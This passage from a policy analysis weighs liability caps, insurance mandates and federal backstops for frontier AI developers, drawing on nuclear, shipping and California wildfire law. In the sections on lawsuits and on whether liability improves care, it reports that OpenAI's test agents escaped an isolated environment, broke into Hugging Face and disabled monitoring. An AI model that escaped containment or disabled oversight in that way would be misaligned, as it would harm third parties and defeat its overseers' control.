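NEIL requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, compares their performance and spreads good practice among them. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), whose title refers to the damage an accident at one plant would do to every other owner. By Trout's account, Rees found INPO very effective. In one case it got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the company's board and the NRC warnings that managers had ignored.

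This is the best example of insurers helping to make a capped industry safer, but the cap does not explain it. NEIL mainly insures the owners' own plants and income, which no liability cap protects. Trout attributes INPO's success to pressure from other companies, the industry's shared dependence on public trust and the constant threat of tougher regulation. INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the NRC's, because both began demanding more of operators after 1979 and every American reactor came under both, leaving no comparison group.

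Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, credits a partnership of government, insurers and power companies with making the industry possible in the 1950s. That seems fairer than crediting the cap alone, since the law that set the cap also provided $500 million of government money.

### Why insurers often make weak regulators

Legal scholars disagree about how often insurers reduce harm in any industry. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers do much of what a regulator does, since they have to assess risks and decide which safety measures are worth having. They can also enforce safety codes and press governments for stricter rules.

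Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack both the ability and the incentive to reduce policyholders' risks. Trout cites such critics as saying that some insurers underprice risks to win customers, and that others encourage policyholders to comply only on paper or to hide information that could be used against them. Competition weakens the incentive because an insurer that pays for safety research cannot stop its rivals from using the results, and one that makes heavy demands may lose customers to a less strict rival.

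Trout argues that nuclear insurance avoids these problems. Owners must buy liability cover and only ANI sells it, so they cannot switch to a less demanding insurer, and ANI has no rivals to copy its work. ANI can therefore press for safety without losing customers, but it may not have enough reason to, because its loss stops at $500 million per site, however bad the accident.

The idea that insurers can act as regulators is less controversial for mutuals. Trout notes that even Abraham and Schwarcz largely accept it, because the firms that set a mutual's rules also pay for one another's accidents. Shipowners' clubs, which have a similar structure, survey ships and generally withdraw cover from a vessel that loses its certificate from a classification society, a body that checks hulls and machinery. Yet club insurance did not stop the *Dali*'s crew from relying on the flushing pump.

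## AI developers' liability, insurance and the caps proposed for them

American law puts no special cap on what an AI developer owes for an accident. Congress has not passed a liability rule for AI, so people harmed by a model must rely on ordinary tort law. They usually have to prove that the developer was careless or its product was defective. If they succeed, the developer owes the full loss. It is unclear how courts will apply these rules to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

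### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because it used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

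A cap on damages would probably do little to limit California's case against OpenAI, which is for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and take any profits the practices produced. The complaint's title does not list compensation for victims among the remedies. The case will test whether a court treats careless AI experiments as unlawful, but it may do little to clarify what a developer owes the people it harms.

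Florida's suit of June 2026 is closer to an ordinary damages claim. Its claims against OpenAI include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But the suit concerns a chatbot's effects on its users, including self-harm, and litigation over many separate injuries of that kind would be quite different from litigation over a single disaster.

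Hugging Face is in much the same position as the farmer downwind of a reactor, because it had no contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's business customers do have contracts, and the standard terms cap its liability to each customer at what that customer paid it in the previous twelve months. A hospital that paid $2 million over that period and lost $50 million could recover at most $2 million. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and other developers offer comparable terms, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, received funding for the report from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes one of the report's recommendations.

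Economic models predict that well-informed customers will demand a lower price or better protection from a risky supplier. This may not hold for AI. CSIS found that large companies often accept terms from model developers that they would refuse from any other supplier, because only a handful of firms sell the most capable models. But these contracts do not bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, so they do not cap developers' liability to third parties.

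The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim for a defect without proving negligence. The 1985 directive let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items, at no less than 70 million European currency units. The new directive drops that option. But the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, quoted by CSIS, thinks the new directive keeps the restrictions that made the old one largely ineffective. In Britain, AI systems mostly count as services or digital content, so victims still have to prove negligence.

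### Insurance for developers and their customers

OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. That is about a ninth of the insured loss from the *Dali* accident. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement in a copyright case, five times the upper figure for OpenAI's cover, and is paying it from its own funds.

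Insurers mainly fear that one mistake by a developer could cause thousands of claims at once. Insurance works by pooling mostly independent risks, but businesses that rely on the same model may suffer from the same defect on the same day. Insurers also have no typical claim on which to base a premium, because AI-related losses have ranged from the C$812 that Air Canada paid over a chatbot's false answer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

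Businesses that use AI may soon lose some of their insurance cover too. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers had filed such requests. One of them, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI.

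An approved exclusion gives an insurer the option of leaving AI out of its policies, so the 80% figure does not mean that 80% of cover has disappeared. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use that option. Many policies still cover injuries and physical damage caused by faulty AI. In May 2026 the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears that AI cannot be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because insurers already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop.

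That market is still small. Armilla sells cover of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, sells up to $50 million. CSIS accepts that specialist cover can grow but points out that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature.

A developer with billions of dollars in assets and only $300 million of insurance still bears most of a large loss itself, so insurance creates little moral hazard and the shortage of cover does not by itself make the developer careless. The shortage mainly harms victims, whom the developer may be unable to pay, and the public, because no insurer has enough at stake to inspect the developer's work.

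OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, insurers that a company owns and funds itself. A captive might keep some money safe for victims if its parent went bankrupt. But unless the captive bought reinsurance, it would add little to what the parent could already pay, and no independent underwriter would have to approve the parent's safety measures.

Whether a developer is judgment-proof depends on its owner as well as its own assets. A lab inside a company like Google might have the whole group's resources behind it, if a court would hold the parent liable. A stand-alone developer has only its own resources, and its market value can overstate what victims would recover, because much of that value consists of profits investors expect in future. Those expectations could collapse after a catastrophe, as they did for Tokyo Electric's shareholders.

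### The Parliament's caps and the Illinois bill

In October 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and caps on compensation. An operator would have owed at most €2 million for deaths and injuries, and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. Each cap covered everyone harmed by one operation of a system. If one operation killed 100 people, their families would have shared at most €2 million, or €20,000 for each death.

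Limits of that size might suit a delivery robot, but they would give a developer almost no reason to prevent a disaster. The European Commission left the limits out of its own 2022 proposal, which it withdrew in 2025.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further for the worst accidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as the bill is formally called, would have freed frontier developers from liability for a "critical harm" that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. It also had to come about in one of two ways:

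- Someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with the model's help.
- The model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The bill would in effect have capped liability for these accidents at zero, while smaller accidents would have stayed under ordinary law. A developer whose negligence let an agent do $900 million of damage could owe all of it, but would owe nothing if the damage grew to $1 billion. Containing the accident could therefore cost the developer $900 million. A developer that deliberately let the damage grow would lose its protection because it had been reckless, but one that was merely slow to respond would keep it.

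To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a summary of its test results. Conditions like these can make a firm more careful, as in the earlier example of a breakable cap.

The Illinois conditions were weaker, because the developer would write its own protocol. The bill listed topics to cover, such as testing and cybersecurity, but set no level of safety for a model to reach. It gave developers a reason to promise less, because a developer could lose its immunity for skipping an expensive test it had promised, but not for leaving that test out of its protocol. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for immunity by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, whatever the agency found.

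OpenAI backed the bill, saying its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and warned against a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). Anat Lior, a legal scholar at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually holds firms liable for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard.

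The bill never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Illinois passed a different law, SB 315, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). The law also requires annual outside audits but gives victims no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

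### Protection for developers that pass an inspection

Bills in some states would protect developers that satisfy an independent inspector. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August 2026, would let the state license private bodies to check AI systems against measurable standards. If a system passed, courts would presume that its developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the inspectors had checked for. A victim could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, lies to the inspectors, or concealment of serious risks discovered later.

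Ohio's bill fixes the main flaw in the Illinois bill, because developers would not set their own standard. But once a system had passed inspection, liability would give its developer no reason to do more than the inspectors required, even if a cheap measure could prevent a disaster the inspectors had not considered. Developers would also choose and presumably pay their inspectors, who might compete by being lenient. Ohio's bill tries to limit this by barring inspectors from owning shares in the companies they check.

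Connecticut has enacted a milder version as a voluntary pilot that starts in July 2027. A court will be able to count a successful inspection as evidence in the developer's favour, but will not presume the developer innocent. This gives the developer more reason to fix problems the inspectors missed than a presumption of innocence would. Fathom, which devised the model for these schemes, has an interest in recommending it.

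### Trout's capped liability with compulsory insurance

Trout proposed in 2024 that frontier developers should have strict, exclusive and limited liability for catastrophes. Exclusive liability is channelled to the developer, so a victim could not claim against a business that used its model. The rule would cover events that cause catastrophic losses and events that easily could have caused them. Developers would have to insure this liability, and Trout expected the government to handle risks that private insurers could not cover at all.

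Trout argued for making developers responsible because they can usually prevent harm at lower cost than the people who use their models. This advantage grows as models become more autonomous and harder for outsiders to understand. He also suspected that the developers that most underestimated the risks would be the most successful, since they would spend less time on caution. Compulsory insurance would make developers pay premiums now for losses that might or might not occur later.

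He defended the cap by pointing out that a developer's assets limit what it can pay anyway. If the law sets a cap well above those assets and requires insurance, victims can claim more money than they could under unlimited liability without insurance. The economic models support this argument, provided that the premium reflects how much care the developer takes.

Trout claimed that a cap far above $200 billion would probably reduce AI developers' activity without making them more careful, but he gave no data. Suppose an accident could do $1 trillion of harm and the cap is $200 billion. If premiums accurately reflected the developer's expected liability, it would pay for any safety measure that averted more than $5 of expected harm per dollar spent, but not for one that averted $3. Raising the cap to $1 trillion would make the developer no more careful only if no available measure averted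 between $1 and $5 per dollar.

That seems unlikely for AI, where a developer can be careful by slowing down. It can test a model for longer, delay its release or train a smaller one, and each option reduces the risk by some amount at some cost. It is also hard to say whether a delay counts as more care or less activity. If a higher cap made a developer wait another three months before releasing a dangerous model, Trout might call that lower activity, but the public would still be safer.

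Trout developed the insurance side of the proposal in 2025. He favoured a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude, over a broad one for everyday harms. He argued that the mandate should lead to a single specialised insurer for a few large developers, ideally a mutual, and should bar developers from relying on pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. This design would stop developers from shopping for a lenient insurer, but the insurer would need far more capacity than any company now offers for AI.

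### A federal backstop

CSIS recommended that Congress prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses, based on the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurance would pay first, then the industry through retrospective premiums, and finally the federal government. CSIS's illustrative amounts are about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. It took them from a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from developers including OpenAI and Anthropic.

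The plan is staged because nobody has the loss data to decide how large the layers should be. CSIS wants the government first to build a database of AI incidents and find out which losses insurers will not cover. It also wants Congress to specify in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides whether one has occurred. It cites a $1.4 billion dispute over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, which the parties settled only in 2024.

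CSIS acknowledges that AI is harder to fit into such a scheme than nuclear power. A reactor stands in one place under one regulator, while a faulty model could harm thousands of businesses in different industries. CSIS overstates how unwilling insurers were to cover commercial nuclear power. It says that the private market had declined to do so on its own, but American insurers had formed their pools before the Act passed.

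The effect on safety would depend on how developers would share the cost of the pool and whether their liability would be capped at the pool's total. CSIS leaves both open. If both followed the Price-Anderson Act, a developer could have less to lose from a catastrophe than it does now.

### Proposals for fuller liability

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a liability shield for AI developers in September 2026, after a safety researcher at Anthropic had put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at up to 10%. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that developers could not warn of such a risk and also ask the government to take on the liability, and that they could slow down "any time they want to."

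Bessent's position would leave ordinary tort law in place, so by itself it would not give victims new claims or make developers better able to pay. It also poses a problem for the CSIS plan, because he objected to the government taking responsibility for developers' losses. The treasury secretary decides which events qualify under the existing federal backstop for terrorism.

In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from their AI agents, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, offers state legislatures a more sweeping model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, with no limit on damages.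 It would cap only the civil penalties owed to the state, at $5 million per violation, and that cap would not apply to attacks on critical infrastructure.

The institute's model bill defines a catastrophe much as Illinois's SB 3444 did, with thresholds of 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage. It would make liability automatic at roughly the point where SB 3444 would have ended it.

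Every frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model would be liable for the whole loss, and could then seek a contribution from the others. A developer that published its model for anyone to modify would remain liable for five years for any catastrophe it could reasonably have foreseen. Developers could not use contracts to shift the cost to customers. These rules resemble the Florida law that made oil owners liable for spills from hired ships, and should similarly discourage rich companies from leaving dangerous work to poor ones.

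Under the bill, a parent company is liable only if it has day-to-day control over how its subsidiary develops AI, so a parent wary of liability might stay out of those decisions. The bill also does not require insurance, so a developer could still owe far more than it can pay. The small oil producers in Texas became more careful when the state made them arrange beforehand for the money they might owe, which this bill would not require of AI developers.

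Benjamin Gil Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) proposes that when a frontier developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. This would give developers a reason to watch one another. The proposal resembles a retrospective premium, except that the responsible developer would have to use up its own resources before the others paid anything.

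Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, which would raise money from investors instead. An investor earns interest but loses the original sum if a defined disaster happens. Insurers have long used these bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer that investors considered safe could borrow at a lower rate, so the bonds could reward care much as a risk-based premium does. However, investors would find it as hard as insurers do to tell how safe a developer is.

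A hypothetical accident shows how these proposals would change incentives. Suppose there are five frontier developers with $20 billion each, and one of them faces a 0.2% chance each year of a $100 billion accident for which it would be liable under ordinary law. It has no insurance unless the law requires it. The table shows who would pay for the accident and how much the developer would gain each year by halving the risk.

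| Rule | Who pays the victims | Developer's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Current American law | The developer, $20 billion | $20 million |
| Illinois SB 3444, conditions met | Not the developer | Nothing |
| Trout, $200 billion cap, fully insured at accurate premiums | Insurers, $100 billion | $100 million |
| CSIS, with a $20 billion pool shared equally and no liability above it | Insurer, $0.5 billion; all five developers, $20 billion; government, $79.5 billion | $4.5 million |
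| Future of Life Institute | The developer, $20 billion | $20 million |
| Friedman | The developer, $20 billion; the other four, $80 billion | $20 million, plus $80 million for the other four |

The institute's bill does no better than current law here because the example assumes that victims win under either one. In practice, strict liability would make it easier for victims to win, which would increase the developer's expected cost. The CSIS figure is low because the developer would pay only a fifth of the pool. Congress could raise the figure by making the developer at fault pay more.

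Trout's rule gives the strongest incentive, but only if someone sells $100 billion of cover and prices it accurately. Friedman's rule needs no insurer, but the other developers must be able to influence the careless one, which may be a commercial rival with secrets to protect. An accident large enough to exhaust one developer's resources could also reduce the value of all the others just when they had to pay.

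### Whether liability would make developers more careful

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will improve AI safety, given the record of cyber insurance. By CSIS's account, they found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow safety requirements, enforced them inconsistently and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped to pay for further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form, without waiting for insurers to gather the data.

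Trout's single insurer would avoid the competition that weakened cyber insurance, but it would still have to understand the models, which is becoming harder in some cases. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in a June 2026 analysis, cited by CSIS, that insurers could not evaluate such models. A law requiring developers to carry insurance could also require them to give the insurer access to their models.

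Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) raises a different problem, that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. A developer that tests its model for dangerous behaviour creates a record of what it knew. If the model later causes harm, that record can help victims prove that the developer was negligent or reckless.

California's suit shows how this could happen. The state cites OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as a reason the company should have expected one. It also uses OpenAI's report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its published research on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that the company should publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of missing signs that its agents had escaped and of refusing to share information, so a developer could not count on the idea that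 knowing or saying less would protect it.

The liability rule affects how serious this problem is. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove what the developer knew, so investigating a risk adds less to the developer's potential liability. Under SB 3444, a developer would have lost its immunity if it was reckless, which usually involves knowing about a danger and ignoring it. The bill would also have waived its publication requirements if a developer did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Both provisions would have given developers some reason not to investigate risks too closely.

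It is hard to tell from developers' recent behaviour how much liability affects their investment in safety. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and published technical reports, months before California sued. It may have wanted to reduce its liability, but it also had to reassure customers, satisfy regulators and protect its own systems. It might have made the same changes even if a cap had limited its liability.

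Insurance is more clearly linked to outside testing. AIUC insures only companies that obtain a safety certificate for their AI agents, with independent evaluations every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a policyholder in February 2026. This shows that a company will accept regular testing to get insurance, but not that the testing made the product safer, since careful companies may be the most willing to apply. A $50 million policy is also weak evidence of how a frontier developer would respond to the risk of a catastrophe.

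OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests the company thought protection from catastrophic claims was worth having, although it also wanted a uniform national rule. Anthropic opposed the same protection, though it would have benefited too. Neither position shows how much either company would spend on safety with or without a cap.

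## Tying an AI cap to money: fixed sums, revenue, assets and insurance

A legislature that decided to cap AI developers' liability would need a way to set the cap's size. Shipping law uses a ship's tonnage and aviation law uses an aircraft's weight, neither of which an AI model has. The simplest alternatives are a fixed sum or a share of the developer's revenue, assets or available insurance.

When a cap rises with something the firm controls, the firm in effect pays a tax on it. The yearly tax on each additional unit is

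(chance that harm exceeds the cap) × (increase in the cap per unit).

Suppose the cap is 10% of revenue, and there is a 0.2% chance each year of an accident that does more harm than the cap. Another dollar of revenue raises the cap by 10 cents and the firm's expected liability by 0.02 cents a year. This acts as a tax on revenue, amounting to $200,000 a year on an additional $1 billion. The calculation assumes that the firm or its insurer could pay the higher cap. If an accident would bankrupt the firm long before its liability reached the cap, raising the cap costs it nothing.

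No company would turn away $1 billion of sales to save $200,000, but it might book the sales through another subsidiary if that cost almost nothing. For rare catastrophes, the tax is therefore more likely to change where a firm books its sales than how much it sells. The tax's merits also depend on what it falls on. A tax on dangerous uses of a model would be welcome, but the American law that ties a shipowner's cap to the ship's value slightly favours cheap ships.

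### Four tests and three developers

A good index would pass four tests:

- It rises and falls with the harm a developer's models could do.
- The developer cannot easily manipulate it.
- Outsiders can verify it.
- It produces a cap high enough to leave the developer a reason to take care.

Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, illustrate how the candidate caps perform. Each has a 0.2% chance a year of a catastrophe for which it would be liable. C is far smaller than B but has an equally dangerous model, which it built cheaply using techniques that larger companies had already developed.

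| Developer | Yearly revenue | Net assets | Cost of training run | Harm in a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $200 billion | $2 billion | $100 billion |
| B | $1 billion | $5 billion | $200 million | $20 billion |
| C | $20 million | $100 million | $30 million | $20 billion |

### A fixed sum

A fixed cap is easy to verify, and a developer cannot lower it, so it imposes no implicit tax. Its weakness is that it stays the same however dangerous a model is.

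A fixed cap also helps only the developers that could have paid more than the cap. If the cap is $10 billion, A owes $10 billion after a catastrophe instead of $100 billion. B and C gain nothing, because they would go bankrupt before reaching the cap. A legislature that chose a fixed sum to protect small developers would therefore mostly protect the largest ones.

Inflation erodes a fixed sum unless the law adjusts it. The $560 million cap that Congress set for nuclear accidents in 1957 had lost about 60% of its value by the time of Three Mile Island. The space-launch chapter of the U.S. Code (2010) still limited the insurance a launch company must carry for third-party claims to $500 million, a figure that dates from 1988 and had lost almost half its value to inflation by 2010.

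A law can easily index a fixed cap to inflation, but the harm an AI model could do may grow much faster than prices. Legislators would then have to revise the cap every few years, and each revision would give developers a chance to lobby.

### A share of revenue

A cap of 10% of revenue would be $6 billion for A, $100 million for B and $2 million for C. B's cap is 50 times C's, although their models are equally dangerous. Revenue partly tracks everyday harm, since a developer with more customers has more chances to injure somebody. But it is a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe, which may need only one customer or none. AI agents can do harm before any customer uses them, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

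A cap based on revenue can be very low even for a developer that investors value highly. By Trout's figures, Elon Musk's company xAI was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year in December 2024, and investors valued it at $80 billion three months later. A cap of 10% of annual revenue would have limited its liability to $10 million. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars to train its first model but had not yet sold anything would have a cap of zero.

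Revenue can also change quickly. OpenAI's rose from $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and the company projected $13 billion for 2025. A cap of 10% of revenue would have risen from $20 million to $1.3 billion in three years. That is at least the right direction, and Congress would have had to raise a fixed cap several times to keep up. But the law would have to define which revenue counts. Young companies often quote "annualized" revenue, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which can be far above the past year's total for a company growing this fast.

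Auditors can check revenue fairly easily, but manipulation is a bigger problem. A group could let one subsidiary train and release its models while another sold the subscriptions. Victims would then sue the first subsidiary, which would have hardly any revenue. Counting the whole group's revenue would prevent this, but it would not help with developers that give their models away, since they have little revenue and cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

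### A share of assets or market value

A cap set at half of net assets would be $100 billion for A, $2.5 billion for B and $50 million for C. A's cap would cover the whole catastrophe. Because the cap never exceeds what a developer has, it is more realistic than a large fixed sum, but B and C would still have very different caps for the same danger.

The obvious way to manipulate a cap based on assets is to put the dangerous work in a subsidiary that has few of them, as large American firms seem to have done by moving hazardous operations into small companies. If B moved its model into a subsidiary worth $100 million, the cap would drop from $2.5 billion to $50 million. B's expected liability would fall from $5 million a year to $100,000, and the saving would easily cover the legal fees.

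However, B would have an even stronger reason to do this if there were no cap. It could then lose all $5 billion, so the same subsidiary would save it $9.8 million a year, provided that no court made the parent pay. The asset index does create a new problem in A's case. Without a cap, A would still owe the full $100 billion after a catastrophe even if it had paid a $20 billion dividend. With a cap of half its net assets, the dividend would lower the cap to $90 billion and save A $20 million a year.

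Net assets also depend on how a company raises money. A data centre adds to a developer's net assets if shareholders fund it, but not if the developer borrows the money. The index therefore slightly rewards debt, which leaves a company less able to survive an accident.

Accounts can omit much of what an AI developer owns. Trout points out that the assets of the younger companies are mostly algorithms, brands and their employees' knowledge. Accountants generally leave out the value of software techniques a company has developed itself. Employees can also leave, and California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor.

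Market value includes these things, and managers are unlikely to drive down their own share price to reduce a cap. But market value is volatile, and it falls after an accident. Edison International, the parent of the utility Southern California Edison, lost $10 billion of market value within days of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, according to Brattle's *Wildfire Financial Risks for Utilities* (2025). A cap based on its value after the fires, when victims began to file claims, would have been lower than one based on its value before them.

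Using the average price over the year before an accident would settle the size of the cap, but the company might still be unable to pay it. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, so a cap of 10% of its value would have been $30 billion. Trout was unsure whether the company could survive even an unexpected $20 billion bill. It did not have the cash, and its investors might have put in more money or tried to withdraw. He thought the same bill would probably bankrupt smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, while Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it.

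### California's wildfire law

California has tried an asset index on companies that can cause catastrophes. If a utility's power lines start a wildfire, the utility is strictly liable for the property damage, and neither that liability nor victims' other claims are capped. Wildfires in 2017 and 2018 bankrupted the state's largest utility, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E). In response, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) created a Wildfire Fund, which pays large claims with money from utilities' shareholders and customers.

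After the fund has paid, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the utility acted reasonably. The utility has to repay the fund, up to a cap, only if the CPUC finds that it did not. The California Wildfire Fund's *Participating Utility Companies* explains that a utility that was only partly at fault repays in proportion. The cap therefore limits what the utility loses without reducing what victims receive, as long as the fund has money.

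The cap over any three calendar years is 20% of the utility's "transmission and distribution equity rate base". This is the shareholder-financed part of its power lines and related equipment, on which the CPUC and federal regulators let it earn a profit. Officials calculate this base from reports the utilities already file, so it is easy to verify. California Wildfire Fund's *Appendix 1* (2024) gives the resulting caps, which the table compares with a measure of fire hazard from the same law.

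| Utility | Share of hazard | Cap in 2020 | Cap in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 64.2% | $2.72 billion | $3.33 billion |
| Southern California Edison | 31.5% | $3.08 billion | $3.87 billion |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 4.3% | $0.91 billion | $1.21 billion |

The legislature needed the hazard measure to divide contributions to the fund. The measure is an average of each utility's share of the land and its share of the power lines in high-risk districts, with credit for past spending on fire safety. By this measure PG&E poses twice the hazard of Southern California Edison, yet its cap is lower. San Diego Gas & Electric's cap is more than a third of PG&E's, although its share of the hazard is only a fifteenth of PG&E's. These comparisons slightly overstate the mismatch between caps and hazard, because a single fire near San Diego could cost as much as one near San Francisco. Still, the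 legislature had a measure of hazard and did not use it to set the caps.

Utilities have little reason to hold down this index, because a larger rate base earns them more profit. Suppose a utility had a 5% chance each year of causing a fire, in the CPUC's judgment, with costs above its cap. Each additional dollar of equity would add 20 cents to the cap and so one cent to the utility's expected yearly repayments, but it would also earn about ten cents a year in profit. Utilities also need the CPUC's permission to transfer their power lines to another company. AI developers have neither a regulated profit on their assets nor a regulator that controls where they keep them, so they could manipulate the index much more easily.

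Tying a cap to assets can also penalize spending on safety equipment. An insulated power line, for example, adds to a utility's rate base and so raises its cap. The 2019 law avoided some of this by keeping the first $5 billion of the utilities' fire-safety investments out of the equity rate base, though the purpose of that exclusion was to save customers money.

The law's more useful idea for AI may be its conditions for keeping the cap. A utility loses the cap if it acted with "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others" or if it has no valid safety certificate. To get a certificate, it needs a state-approved fire-prevention plan, a board committee with safety experience, and executive pay that depends partly on safety. It must also report every quarter on how it is carrying out the plan. If a utility has a certificate, the CPUC also treats its conduct as reasonable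 unless somebody raises a serious doubt.

This condition is stronger than the one in Illinois's failed AI bill, which would have let developers write their own safety protocols without anyone's approval. But a certificate mostly shows that a utility has the right plans and committees, and all three utilities had one by January 2026. Edison International says in *Commitments and Contingencies* that its equipment was likely associated with the start of the January 2025 Eaton Fire. The suspected equipment is an idle transmission line. An AI safety certificate could have the same weakness if it covered a developer's procedures but not the model that caused the harm.

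Nobody can yet say whether the cap has affected safety. By December 2024 the CPUC had not finished any case under the law. The CPUC's *Senate Bill 254 Information and Recommendations* (2026) credits the fire-prevention plans with making the utilities' equipment much safer. It also says that utilities overspend on prevention because they could have to pay billions even for fires they could not reasonably have prevented. Between 2019 and 2024 the state authorized about $40 billion in fire prevention and liability costs, which customers have paid or will pay. This spending is weak evidence about the cap, because the state requires the safety work and customers pay for most of it.

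Who pays for losses below the cap may matter more. Since 2023 Southern California Edison's customers have funded its first $1 billion of wildfire losses each year, in place of commercial insurance. Shareholders contribute at most $12.5 million. By the end of 2025 the company had recorded $1.1 billion of losses from the Eaton Fire, which cost its shareholders $9 million after tax. Further claims go to the Wildfire Fund, which started with about $21 billion. The California Wildfire Fund (2025) warned that the Eaton Fire could use up all its money. If the CPUC held the company responsible for $21 billion of claims, a cap at the 2023 level would limit its repayment to less than a fifth of that.

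The cap in the 2019 law lasts only as long as the fund, so a fire large enough to exhaust the fund could also end shareholders' protection when the utility most needed it.

When the legislature added a second account for later fires in 2025, it kept the 20% cap but changed the year used to measure the assets. Under Public.Law's *Public Utilities Code section 3299.10*, officials now use the year the fire starts, whereas the 2019 law used the year the CPUC ruled against the utility. An AI law should copy this change, or go further and use the year before the accident, so that a developer cannot shrink its cap while the case is under way.

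Californian legislators have been less willing to cap what victims can claim. In August 2026 they rejected a bill to do so and set up a faster payment programme instead, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California lawmakers side with wildfire victims, reject bill to limit utility payouts* (2026). A month later Southern California Edison was asking for a special session on limiting utilities' liability, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers Depart* (2026).

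### The insurance a developer can buy

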